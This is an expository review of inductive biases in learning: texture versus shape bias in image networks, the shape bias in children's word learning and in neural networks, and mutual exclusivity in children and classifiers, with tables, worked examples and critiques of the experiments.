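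A network can depend more on shape in ordinary photographs and still answer by texture when the two conflict. Suppose a network divides an image into 49 regions and adds up points for each category. Each region containing part of the outline gives 3 points to the category that matches the shape, and each region containing texture gives 1 point to the category that matches the texture. In an ordinary photograph, a cat might fill 20 regions, 10 of them on its outline, so shape supplies 30 of the 50 points for "cat". In a conflict image with the same cat outline, elephant skin covers all 49 regions, so "elephant" wins by 49 points to 30.

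Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which is one of three faults that Burgert and colleagues find in the test. Geirhos and colleagues had already run a version that avoided this, in which they cut textures out along an object's silhouette and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker in that version, as the objection predicts, though Geirhos and colleagues considered those images harder to interpret.

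The second fault is that the texture images also contain colours and pieces of contour. A "bottle texture" is full of small bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may be recognising their shape. The third fault is that people answered by clicking on icons, which show the outlines of objects and could have nudged them towards shape.

The alternative is to suppress one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. Burgert and colleagues chose 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet50 classified with high confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people took the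 same test, choosing from a list of category names instead of icons.

The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each learner kept:

| Learner | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
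| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional design) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when most of the texture was removed, but only 28% when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test had made this look like a preference for texture. The other ResNet50 in the table kept 62% without local shape. Since both have the same architecture, the difference must come from training. EfficientNet, however, did no better than the standard ResNet50 when local shape was removed. CLIP's results were closest to people's overall.

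The results undermine the claim that these networks rely almost entirely on texture, but they do not show that networks treat texture as people do. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy, while the standard ResNet50 lost about 20%.

The comparison between 80% and 28% also depends on how thoroughly each method removed its cue. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter, at nearly the same setting as in this comparison, left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the shuffle removed more of its cue. Burgert and colleagues report similar patterns with other ways of suppressing each cue, but acknowledge that no method removes one cue completely and leaves the rest alone. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. Some newer training methods use similar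 alterations, which could make newer networks look more robust than they are.

The scoring rule affects the comparison with people. The main results count a network's answer as correct only if it gives the correct category a probability above 0.5. Counting its most probable category as its answer seems fairer, since people pick the best option. Under that rule, the standard ResNet50's figure for local shape rises from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rises from 65% to 75%, almost the same as people's.

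Texture matters more with all 1,000 ImageNet categories than with fewer categories. A ResNet50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy per category when the filter reduced texture, and 24% when shuffling disrupted local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. Many ImageNet categories are dog breeds with similar outlines, so the larger loss of accuracy from reducing texture is not surprising.

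Burgert and colleagues also trained the same network design on other kinds of image. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so texture would be the most useful cue for a network to learn from them.

### A test with separate cues

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both the score and the images. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape score of 80%. A network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same score, although it recognises each cue ten times as often.

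The problem arises with real networks. In Hermann and colleagues' experiment on training objectives, training ResNet-50 to predict rotation raised its shape score from 21.9% to 32.3% because answers by texture fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. The share of images it classified by shape barely changed, from 13.5% to 14.2%. By contrast, the distortions in the earlier table raised that share from 11.7% to 38.3%.

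The shape score also depends on which answers the test permits. Suppose a network's first three guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". If the list of permitted answers includes "cat" but not "rabbit", the network is credited with recognising a cat. Kim and colleagues found that when any ImageNet category was allowed, convolutional networks identified the shape in an average of 4% of the original conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two averages gives a shape score of 16% when any category is allowed and 40% with the restricted list.

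People have trouble with the images too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. In the original experiment, where the human score was 96%, people may sometimes have chosen shape because they could not tell what the texture was. Geirhos and colleagues had noted in 2018 that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

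The replacement test, called REFINED-BIAS, presents each cue in pure form. It has ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 images of each. Agreement between people was 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures. The network ranks all its categories from most to least likely, and its sensitivity to a cue is

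$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct category for image $i$. A correct first guess counts 1, a correct second guess 0.5, and a correct answer in hundredth place 0.01. Dividing the shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities gives a shape preference, but Kim and colleagues report the sensitivities as well.

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, which is almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the original. Adversarial training exposes a network to tiny alterations designed to cause errors. It produced a large shift towards shape on the original test, but on the new one it produced no significant shift in preference and no increase in sensitivity to either cue. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, networks that were more sensitive to either shape or texture tended to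 be more accurate on ImageNet.

Kim and colleagues defend their test partly by showing that it gives the results they expected, for example that training designed to encourage the use of shape raises the preference for shape. This is weak support, because some of those expectations came from earlier work on the same question, and two of the training methods had only three networks each. More fundamentally, each image in the test has a single cue, so shape and texture never conflict. The test measures how well a network recognises clocks by shape and strawberries by texture, and a network could be equally good at both and still always follow texture when the two disagree.

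### What "texture bias" can still mean

Geirhos and his co-authors do not seem to have replied publicly to either critique. Geirhos co-authored the study of vision-language models, which used the cue-conflict images as a standard measure, but that study appeared before both critiques. Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for texture, but this hardly conflicts with the 2018 paper, which had already attributed the preference to training data.

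The original finding holds for a particular set of conflict images, which combine the outline of one object with the texture of another spread over the whole picture. When a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training names one of the two objects, it usually names the one that matches the texture, whereas people usually name the one that matches the outline. The finding doesn't establish that the network ignores shape in ordinary photographs or would fail without texture. It also doesn't extend to every convolutional network, since the same design can favour either shape or texture depending on how engineers crop and distort its training images.

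In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an image network partly to imitate a network that had learned from event cameras, which record changes in brightness and so mostly capture edges. The trained network's answers on the cue-conflict images moved closer to people's, and shuffling pieces of an image hurt its performance more than an ordinary network's. Citing Burgert and colleagues, they describe the cue-conflict result as a shift in preference towards shape, not as proof that the network relies less on texture, and treat the cue-conflict and shuffling tests as complementary.

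## What a made-up word is taken to name: shape, colour or texture

The cue-conflict test uses cats and elephants, which appear thousands of times in a network's training data. Psychologists who study word learning use made-up words instead, because nobody knows what a "dax" is until the experimenter shows them one.

In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children a roughly U-shaped wooden object and called it a dax. According to Scientific American, they then brought out seven other toys. Some had the dax's shape but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some matched it in size and texture but not in shape. Two- and three-year-olds extended the word to toys of the same shape, whatever their size or texture. Adults did the same, more consistently. This tendency to extend a label to things of the same shape, rather than the same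 colour, texture or size, is called the *shape bias*.

Sometimes the researchers held up two toys and asked which was a dax, so the child had to choose between candidate concepts. At other times they held up one toy and asked, "Is this a dax?" A child can answer no to that question every time, and should if she thinks a dax has to match the original in every respect.

Shape can even outweigh function. *Objects' Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development* (Maugh, 1998) summarises a later study by Landau, in which children were more likely to use "comb" for a comb-shaped piece of writing paper than for a toy rake or a plastic fork, either of which could have worked as a comb. But experiments by Diesendruck and colleagues (2003) and by Cimpian and Markman (2005) suggest that the early studies overstated the preference for shape. If an adult demonstrates what an unfamiliar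 object does, and this function explains why it has those parts, preschoolers may instead extend its name to objects with the same function. Children seem to rely on shape when they know little else about the object.

### Teaching toddlers to go by shape

At 17 months, children don't yet consistently extend new names by shape. Smith, Jones and colleagues tested whether learning names for things could produce this bias towards shape in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002). Eight toddlers came in once a week for seven weeks and played with four pairs of objects, called wifs, zups, daxes and lugs. The objects in each pair had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. An experimenter named each object at least ten times in a session. Partway through, the experimenter brought out another object that matched one of the pair in colour and the other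 in texture but had a different shape. The experimenter said that it was not a dax and put it away.

The trained words were not ambiguous, because the examples ruled out colour and texture. The test of inductive bias came in the ninth week, with new objects and new names such as "teema". Each toddler saw one teema, which gave no evidence of whether the name referred to shape, colour or texture. The toddler then had to find another teema among three objects, each matching the first in only one of these properties.

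A second experiment with 24 toddlers and six weekly sessions varied the training. One group repeated the original training. Another played with the same pairs but never heard names for them. A third learned four names, two for pairs that matched in colour and two for pairs that matched in texture. The table gives the average share of choices that followed shape, where guessing would give 33%:

| Training | Objects from training | New objects with new names |
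|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: shape-based names | 88% | 70% |
| Experiment 1: no training | 36% | 34% |
| Experiment 2: shape-based names | 66% | 65% |
| Experiment 2: same objects, no names | 62% | 32% |
| Experiment 2: names based on colour or texture | 67% (by the trained property) | 34% |

The toddlers who heard no names had clearly noticed the shapes, because they extended names by shape when the experimenter later named the objects they had played with. They didn't do this for unfamiliar objects. For that, they evidently needed to hear that things with matching shapes share a name, as well as learn that some things come in matching shapes.

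The training also seemed to affect the toddlers' learning at home. By their parents' reports, the trained group in the first experiment gained an average of 41 object names during the study, compared with 14 in the untrained group, while both groups gained similar numbers of other words. Weekly visits might have led parents to encourage more naming at home, which is one reason all three groups in the second experiment made the same visits. Smith and colleagues report that the second experiment replicated the vocabulary result.

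Each group had only eight toddlers. The test statistic reported for the 70% figure implies a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 86%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

### A belief about words in general

The trained toddlers interpreted "teema" using a belief about names, that things with the same name have the same shape. A belief about what things with the same label generally have in common is an *overhypothesis*, an idea that goes back to Nelson Goodman. In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) argue that some overhypotheses must be innate, because learning could not begin without any, but that a learner can acquire the rest from examples.

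Their model learns at two levels at once. For each word, it estimates how a feature such as shape is distributed among the things the word names. Across all words, it estimates a number $\alpha$ that describes how mixed such categories tend to be. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, nearly all the members of a category share one shape. If $\alpha$ is large, each category contains about the same mixture of shapes as the world at large. Suppose the learner has seen $n$ examples of a word, $n_v$ of them with shape $v$, and that a share $\beta_v$ of all objects have that shape. The probability that the next example has shape $v$ is

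$$\frac{n_v + \alpha\beta_v}{n + \alpha}$$

In a simplified version of the toddlers' training, there are ten equally common shapes, so $\beta_v = 0.1$, and likewise ten colours and ten textures. For each feature, the learner considers only two values of $\alpha$, 0.1 and 10, and initially treats them as equally likely. The full model allows a continuous range. After one example of a word, the chance that the next example has the same shape is 1.01/1.1 (92%) if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 2/11 (18%) if $\alpha$ is 10.

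All four training pairs match in shape. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the probability of four matches in a row is $0.92^4$, about 0.71. If $\alpha$ is 10, it is $0.18^4$, about 0.001. The learner therefore now favours the small $\alpha$ for shape by about 650 to 1. None of the pairs match in colour or texture, so by a similar calculation the learner favours the large $\alpha$ for each of these by 10,000 to 1.

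After seeing one teema, the learner assigns a probability of about 92% to the next teema having the same shape and about 18% to it having the same colour. Among the three test objects, the shape match is roughly 50 times as likely to be a teema as either the colour match or the texture match, so the learner should choose it about 96% of the time. Before training, the learner treated all three features alike, so each object had a one-in-three chance. The toddlers went from choosing the shape match about a third of the time to choosing it 70% of the time. There is no reason to expect them to reach 96%, because that figure depends on the values of $\alpha$ chosen for the example and toddlers don't always follow instructions.

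Examples that fit two candidate concepts equally well can't change the odds between them, as the section on learning theory showed. An overhypothesis about what words name can change those odds, because the learner gets evidence for it from other words. Seeing eight objects labelled with four names is enough for a learner to decide how to understand a fifth name from one example.

The model receives shape, colour and texture as separate features, so it doesn't explain how a child comes to treat shape as one property. Smith and colleagues left open whether learning names depends on an existing sense of shape or helps to create it. A preference for shape would also be a poor guide to words such as "sand", which name a material. Kemp and colleagues therefore built another model that sorts categories into kinds, such as objects and substances, as it learns.

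### Image networks that name from one example

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a version of the children's task to Inception, a convolutional network from 2015 that they had trained on ImageNet. Each trial used photographs of three objects, two labelled and one unlabelled. One labelled object matched the unlabelled one only in shape, and the other matched it only in colour. The unlabelled object received the label of whichever photograph produced more similar activity in the network's last layer. The shape preference score is the share of trials in which it received the shape match's label.

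Linda Smith supplied photographs of objects from her experiments with children. These made ten sets of three, each on five backgrounds. The score was 0.68 on these sets and 0.97 on 30 others that the researchers found through an image search. A second system, which used Inception's features but was further trained to name things from a single example, scored 0.70 and 1.00 respectively.

This result is consistent with the finding that ImageNet networks classify the cue-conflict images by texture, because Ritter and colleagues compared shape with colour, and a network could prefer texture to shape and shape to colour. Ritter and colleagues' result differs from that of Hermann and Lampinen, whose networks favoured colour over shape when both predicted the label equally well. Hermann and Lampinen trained their networks on artificial images, and colour is probably a much less reliable guide to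 the label in ImageNet.

The 0.68 rests on only ten sets of objects, and a different ten might have changed it a good deal. On the searched images, the shape match was sometimes the same kind of thing as the object being named. In one set, the network had to give a silver tuning fork the label of either a black tuning fork or a silver guitar capo. A network that recognised both forks as the same kind of tool would choose the black fork without any general preference for shape.

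Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. On Smith's photographs, the scores averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.05, although the networks had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The score of a single network also rose and fell by up to three standard deviations during training. The researchers advise caution about using such a network to learn new fruits from single pictures, since colour often matters more than shape for fruit.

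Inception learned from about 1,200 photographs in each of 1,000 categories, whereas children usually have a shape bias by the time they know 50 to 100 object words. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, whose untrained network chose shape, colour and texture about equally often, used the toddlers' training scheme to find out how little data a network needs. Its simplest network received each object as 60 binary digits, 20 each for shape, colour and texture, and learned names that depended only on shape. A small convolutional network received pictures of coloured polygons, with texture in a separate channel. The test used objects whose shapes, colours and textures were all new. The study counted a score of 0.7, about what the toddlers reached, as a substantial bias:

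| Input | Names follow | Categories | Examples of each | Score for that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | Shape | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Binary digits | Shape | 2 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Pictures | Shape | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Pictures | Shape | 4 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Pictures | Colour | 2 | 3 | 0.73 |

The network's three examples in each of four categories are close to the two that the toddlers had and the two that Kemp and colleagues' model needed. The comparison favours the network, because it received shapes already separated from colour and texture and went through the examples 200 times. But the toddlers had 17 months of experience that the network lacked.

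The bias depends on the training. When names were assigned by colour, the same convolutional network developed a preference for colour after training on six pictures in total. A colour can be detected from a single pixel, but recognising a shape takes many.

The experimenters counted the test object that produced the most similar activity in a network's inner layer as the network's choice, so none of these networks ever named a new object. Ritter and colleagues also used similarity, though they then attached a label. Similarity inside a network is a reasonable stand-in for naming, but the toddlers heard a new word, and the no-name group suggests that hearing names makes a difference.

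### Sequence models and the missing example

Cacioli's April 2026 preprint, *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, reported that small language models don't form the overhypothesis that nouns name things by shape. Cacioli trained models with 3.4 to 25.6 million weights on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". "Mundi" stands for a shape and appears with every blicket, while the words for colour and texture vary. The training set had 32 such nouns, each with 12 to 16 examples.

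For nouns seen in training, the models always gave the correct shape word a higher probability than a wrong one. For new nouns, they were right 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cacioli concludes that the models memorised their examples without learning that nouns refer to shape.

The main test can't support that conclusion. In it, the model is given an unfamiliar noun, such as "zull", and has to choose which of two shapes a zull has. Under the overhypothesis, zulls share a shape, but it could be either of the two. A child with a perfect shape bias would have to guess, and so would Kemp and colleagues' model. In the toddlers' test, the experimenter always showed one teema before asking for another.

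In a smaller check, Cacioli did give the model an example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". The correct shape word for a zull then rose from an average rank of 5.7 to 4.3 among the model's predictions. But it rose just as much when the question was about a different unfamiliar noun, so the model was repeating a recent word and had not connected it with zulls. This is better evidence of a failure, but perhaps a different one, because the model may have been unable to tell the new nouns apart. Training had never adjusted the numbers that represent them, and the model's internal activity was almost identical for all of them. That would prevent it from attaching a shape to "zull", whatever it had learned about nouns in general.

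A more informative result from Cacioli comes from a set of sentences in which some nouns had a constant texture instead of a constant shape. The models chose the correct texture word at least 98% of the time when given the usual sentence pattern, but at most 24% of the time when given the noun alone. They had apparently learned which sort of word comes next in a particular pattern, not which feature each noun goes with. Cacioli acknowledges that such repetitive sentences may encourage this shortcut, so more varied text could give a different result.

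### Photographs and descriptions of the same objects

Much larger models can learn a new word from examples in the prompt. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and an unspecified version of Claude in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (2025). They photographed ten solid shapes in four colours from several angles, so that the pictures could not have been in any model's training data. They also ran each experiment with written descriptions, such as "a red cube", in place of the photographs.

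There were three tasks:

- **One category.** The model received three objects of the same shape and colour, all with one made-up name. It then had to say whether the name applied to an object that matched only in shape, or only in colour.
- **Two categories.** A green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep". The model had to name a yellow cube or a green sphere.
- **Odd one out.** Among three to six objects, one differed from the rest in shape and another differed in colour. A model that picked the object with the unusual shape was grouping the others by shape.

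Allen and colleagues subtracted the share of answers that followed colour from the share that followed shape. The models leaned towards shape overall, and in both naming tasks all three did so more strongly when given photographs than when given written descriptions.

Results on the odd-one-out task were less consistent. Gemini again relied on shape more with photographs than with text. GPT-4o and Claude showed the reverse, though only Claude's reversal was statistically clear. Gemini's pattern also reversed when there were only three objects to choose from. Allen and colleagues looked through Gemini's answers and found no explanation.

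In text, models relied more on shape when the description put shape first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when it put colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the order as a hint, because people tend to mention what is relevant, often starting with the most distinctive feature. A photograph shows every feature at once, with none emphasised. They did not test this explanation. Ordinary English puts the colour first in "a red cube", so word order could also explain part of the difference between photographs and text.

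In the one-category task, GPT-4o and Claude showed no sign of an order effect. They apparently answered no to both the shape match and the colour match, so the difference between the two was zero. Answering no to both is sensible for a learner that takes the name to mean "red cube".

The researchers also varied the examples they gave Gemini. It tended to accept more shape matches when the three examples came in different colours, as one would hope, since those examples rule out a particular colour as the word's meaning. But its answers were noisy, and it accepted surprisingly little when the examples varied in both features.

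Allen and colleagues tested no people, so the comparison with human shape bias relies on earlier experiments with different objects and questions. They describe their study as preliminary.

### How much an object can change and keep its name

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gradually altered objects and asked people and models whether each object's name still applied. They used image generators to produce 90 objects. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair or a tree frog, 30 were combinations, such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and 30 resembled nothing that exists. They gave every object a made-up name, even the familiar ones, so the chair was called a "blomwich".

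They then changed each object in 11 ways, each in up to 20 steps, which produced 19,176 images. In some series they removed or added parts or deformed the outline. In others they changed the colour, texture, background or drawing style, or degraded the image with noise or compression. The models were Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B, Molmo 2 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which date from 2024 and 2025, so later models may behave differently.

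In the main comparison, a model was given the original with its name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it agreed that both could have the name. Thirty people answered the same question about 800 pairs, with three people rating each pair, for a total of 2,400 judgments.

People and models agreed on which changes matter. Removing or adding parts lowered the ratings most, followed by deforming the shape and roughening the drawing style. Recolouring or resizing made almost no difference to most models, although Molmo 2 gave lower ratings when the colour changed. Tür and colleagues averaged the ratings for seven types of change at eight levels each, then compared the rank order of the averages between people and each model. When they left out one type of change at a time, the correlations ranged from 0.69 for Idefics3 to 0.93 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would mean an identical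 order.

Within a single type of change, the agreement was less consistent. For colour, the correlation was 0.99 for Molmo 2 but −0.52 for Idefics3. Each correlation is based on only eight averages, and if a model rates every recoloured object close to 7, the order of its ratings is mostly noise.

These ratings are also weaker evidence of a shape bias than a forced choice would be. Each altered image changes only one property, so shape never competes with colour in the same picture. People may rate a dog with no legs or head lower than a green dog because shape matters more, or because losing the legs and head is a bigger change. There is no common scale for comparing the size of a change in shape with the size of a change in colour.

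Models and people differed more in how much change they accepted. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the outline, people's average rating had fallen below 3, on the side of disagreement, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the last step, people also rated the wholly invented objects about two points lower than the familiar ones, but the models' ratings hardly depended on whether the object was familiar. Tür and colleagues connect the human pattern with psychological essentialism, the theory that people think of a category as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. People know that a chimpanzee with a missing arm is still a chimpanzee, but they don't know what an invented object can lose before it becomes something else.

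A model might accept a badly damaged object because its concept is broad, or because it tends to agree with whatever a prompt proposes. To separate these explanations, Tür and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of unrelated objects and asked the same question. Its most common rating was 3, or "somewhat disagree", but in 30% of cases it answered 6, or "agree". The study also used a few unrelated pairs as attention checks for its human participants, who all passed. At least some of Qwen2-VL's high ratings for altered objects must therefore come from a tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues did not run this test on the other four models, so the cause of those models' high ratings is still unclear.

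When the researchers checked 100 successive pairs of images by hand, 18 had something wrong, such as a new part appearing while another disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped judge the quality of the images it was later tested on.

In another test, the researchers showed each model the named original among four similar pictures, each with its own caption, followed by the altered version. They then asked it to complete the sentence "This image is best described by the reference". All five models used the made-up name least for familiar objects and most for invented ones. GPT-4o mini preferred the ordinary word especially strongly, although its ratings were the closest to people's. Across conditions, how readily it wrote a name and how highly it rated that name had a correlation of only 0.29, compared with 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

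Tür and colleagues compare this resistance to mutual exclusivity. But the sentence is a request for the best description of a chair, and "chair" is a good answer even for someone who accepts that the chair is also a blomwich.

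## One label per object: mutual exclusivity

In 1988, Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel showed three-year-olds two objects, a familiar one, such as a cup, and one they had no name for. When an experimenter said "Show me the dax", the children tended to pick the unfamiliar object, although nothing they had heard ruled out "dax" as another word for a cup. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* recounts that when only a familiar object was present, they tended to take the new word as the name of one of its parts or attributes. Markman and Wachtel explained both results by mutual exclusivity, the children's assumption that an object has only one label.

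The effect is large. *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience* (Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of 48 papers. On the standard test, typically developing children scored an average of 1.37 standard deviations above chance. In a new experiment, 154 two- and three-year-olds chose the unfamiliar object 84% of the time.

Infants don't start out this way. Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word-learning strategy*, reported that 14-month-olds favoured the familiar object, 16-month-olds favoured neither, and only 17-month-olds favoured the unfamiliar one. Choosing the right object also doesn't mean a child has learned its name. In a 2008 study by Horst and Samuelson, young children generally chose correctly but did poorly when asked for the same object five minutes later.

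### An assumption about words or about speakers

Bleijlevens and Behne (2024) set out three explanations for why a child takes "dax" to mean the unfamiliar object rather than the cup. She may reason that the cup already has a name, so "dax" must be the other thing. She may reason that a speaker who wanted the cup would have said "cup". Or she may simply be drawn to whatever is newest, without reasoning at all. Lewis and colleagues add that the one-label rule could itself be an overhypothesis that the child learns from the many words she already knows.

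The second explanation should apply to more than names. Diesendruck and Markson (2001), in *Children's Avoidance of Lexical Overlap*, found that three-year-olds respond to an unfamiliar fact about an object much as they respond to an unfamiliar name. An assumption that each object has one label does not cover facts. In another experiment, the children's choices depended heavily on what the speaker and the listener both knew.

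However, *Disambiguation of novel labels and referential facts* found that the difference between names and facts grew with age across two groups of children, aged roughly three and a half to five and a half, and adults. It concludes that children begin with a general habit of reasoning by exclusion, which later narrows to words. If so, the two explanations would apply at different ages.

Children who grow up with more than one language hear two or more names for most things, so they should follow the one-label rule less if children learn it from experience. A 2009 study by Byers-Heinlein and Werker, summarised in Bilingualism Matters' *How do infants learn to associate a new word*, measured where 17- and 18-month-olds looked after hearing a new word. Trilingual infants did not favour the new object, and bilingual infants favoured it less consistently than monolinguals. In the pooled results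 of Lewis and colleagues, the effect for multilingual children was 0.57 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 1.28.

More recent studies have often found no difference. In *When Language Background Does Not Matter*, Bleijlevens, Ciesla and Behne (2025) preregistered their analysis and tested 37 monolingual and 37 bilingual three-year-olds, all with German as a first language. Both groups usually chose the unfamiliar object and remembered its name after five minutes, with no detectable difference between them. Each child had only one trial of this kind, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

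The earlier difference might also have come from vocabulary, since bilingual children tend to know fewer words in each language. An infant who isn't sure that a cup is called "cup" has less reason to rule it out as the meaning of a new word. Lewis and colleagues found that giving children more experience with the familiar object's name strengthened the mutual exclusivity effect.

### Why a standard classifier does the opposite

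A standard classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is $L = -\ln p_c$, where $c$ is the correct answer. Substituting the softmax gives $L = -z_c + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the slope of this with respect to each score is

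$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. Each training step moves a score in the direction opposite to its slope. For an answer that is never correct, the slope is simply $p_k$. This is always positive, so every step pushes the score down.

Suppose a network receives a word and has to pick one of three objects, a cup, a ball or a whisk, and no word in its training set refers to the whisk. Each object's score includes a constant that is the same for every word. The table follows these constants alone, starting from zero, with steps equal to the full slope:

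| | Cup | Ball | Whisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before training | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Constants after training on "cup" | 0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| Resulting probabilities | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Constants after training on "ball" | 0.091 | 0.455 | −0.545 |
| Resulting probabilities | 0.337 | 0.485 | 0.178 |

In the first step, the whisk's slope is its probability, 0.333, so its constant falls by 0.333. The ball's constant falls by the same amount but recovers when "ball" comes up, whereas the whisk's never does. If the network then receives "dax", for which it has no trained weights, its answer depends largely on the constants. The whisk's probability is about 18%, down from 33% before training, whereas a child would choose the whisk.

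The network's behaviour is consistent with its training examples, in which each object goes with one word and the whisk is never the answer. For "dax", the first regularity points to the whisk and the second rules it out. Cross-entropy training favours the second.

### Four hundred networks

Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, ran this test on a larger scale. They paired 100 words with 100 objects at random, trained networks on 90 of the pairs, and then tested them on the other ten words. The training pairs did not show which new word went with which unused object, but a network that had learned the one-to-one pattern would put all its probability on the ten unused objects. The score is the total probability on those ten, averaged over the new words, so the ideal is 1 and a network that spreads its probability evenly over all 100 objects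 gets 0.1.

None of the more than 400 networks Gandhi and Lake tested scored close to 1. They varied the activation function, the training method, the learning rate and the techniques for preventing overfitting, and in almost every case the score fell during training to below its starting level. Only a penalty on overconfident predictions prevented this, and it kept the score at the level of an untrained network. Training on thousands of pairs didn't help in informal experiments. Removing the constants didn't help either, presumably because training also adjusts the other weights that feed the unused outputs. The score also fell in networks that translate whole sequences of words, reaching near zero after a few training steps.

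Gandhi and Lake then asked whether the children's assumption would help a machine. They went through collections of translated sentences in random order and checked how often a source sentence with a previously unseen word had a translation that also contained one. From English to German, this happened more than 90% of the time for roughly the first 4,000 sentence pairs and more than half the time for the first 37,000. Translations of these sentences were always more likely to contain an unseen word than translations in general. This measure is indirect, since the new German word need not be the translation of the new English one.

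For images, they drew photographs from ImageNet with some categories much more common than others, as in everyday life. The chance that the next photograph belonged to an unseen category stayed above 5% for about 112,000 photographs, but a classifier trained on such a sequence gave the unseen categories less than 5% of its probability after about 9,000. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the figures were about 161,000 and 43,000.

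To estimate the benefit of mutual exclusivity, the experimenters raised a network's scores for all unseen categories whenever a character came from one of them. The network's loss on those characters fell. But the experimenters supplied the information that a character was new, and recognising this is the hard part for a real system. The networks also started with an output for every category they would ever be shown, which a child does not have.

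Networks can learn mutual exclusivity if their training requires it. *Learning word-referent mappings and concepts from raw inputs* (2020) produced the effect with just a few extra trials in which a new word appeared with pictures it did not match, but notes that children don't get such signals in realistic conditions.

### Making words compete for objects

In Gandhi and Lake's networks, the probabilities over objects add up to 1 for each word, which makes objects compete for a word but lets several words name the same object. *Deep daxes* (Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda, 2020) added competition between words for an object, both in the training loss and in the choice at test time.

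Their model turns each word and each object into a list of 200 numbers, and measures how well a word $w$ matches an object $o$ by the cosine similarity of the two lists. One version of the training loss is

$$L_w = \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \cos(w, o) + \cos(w_i, o)\bigr)$$

where $w_i$ is a negative example, a word drawn at random that doesn't belong with the object. If a book appears with the word "book" and the random word is "duck", training moves "book" towards the object and "duck" away from it. A second version keeps the word fixed and draws random objects instead, and a third adds the two losses together.

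At test time, the simplest method is to choose the object most similar to the word. The alternative, which puts the second explanation of the children's behaviour in mathematical form, uses Bayes' rule to infer what the speaker probably meant. If all the objects present are equally likely topics, the best choice is the object with the highest $p(w \mid o)$, the probability that a speaker who wanted object $o$ would use word $w$.

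Suppose the model has learned "book" well and knows nothing about "dax", so that "dax" is equally similar to both objects:

| Similarity | Book | Whisk |
|---|---|---|
| "book" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "dax" | 0.3 | 0.3 |

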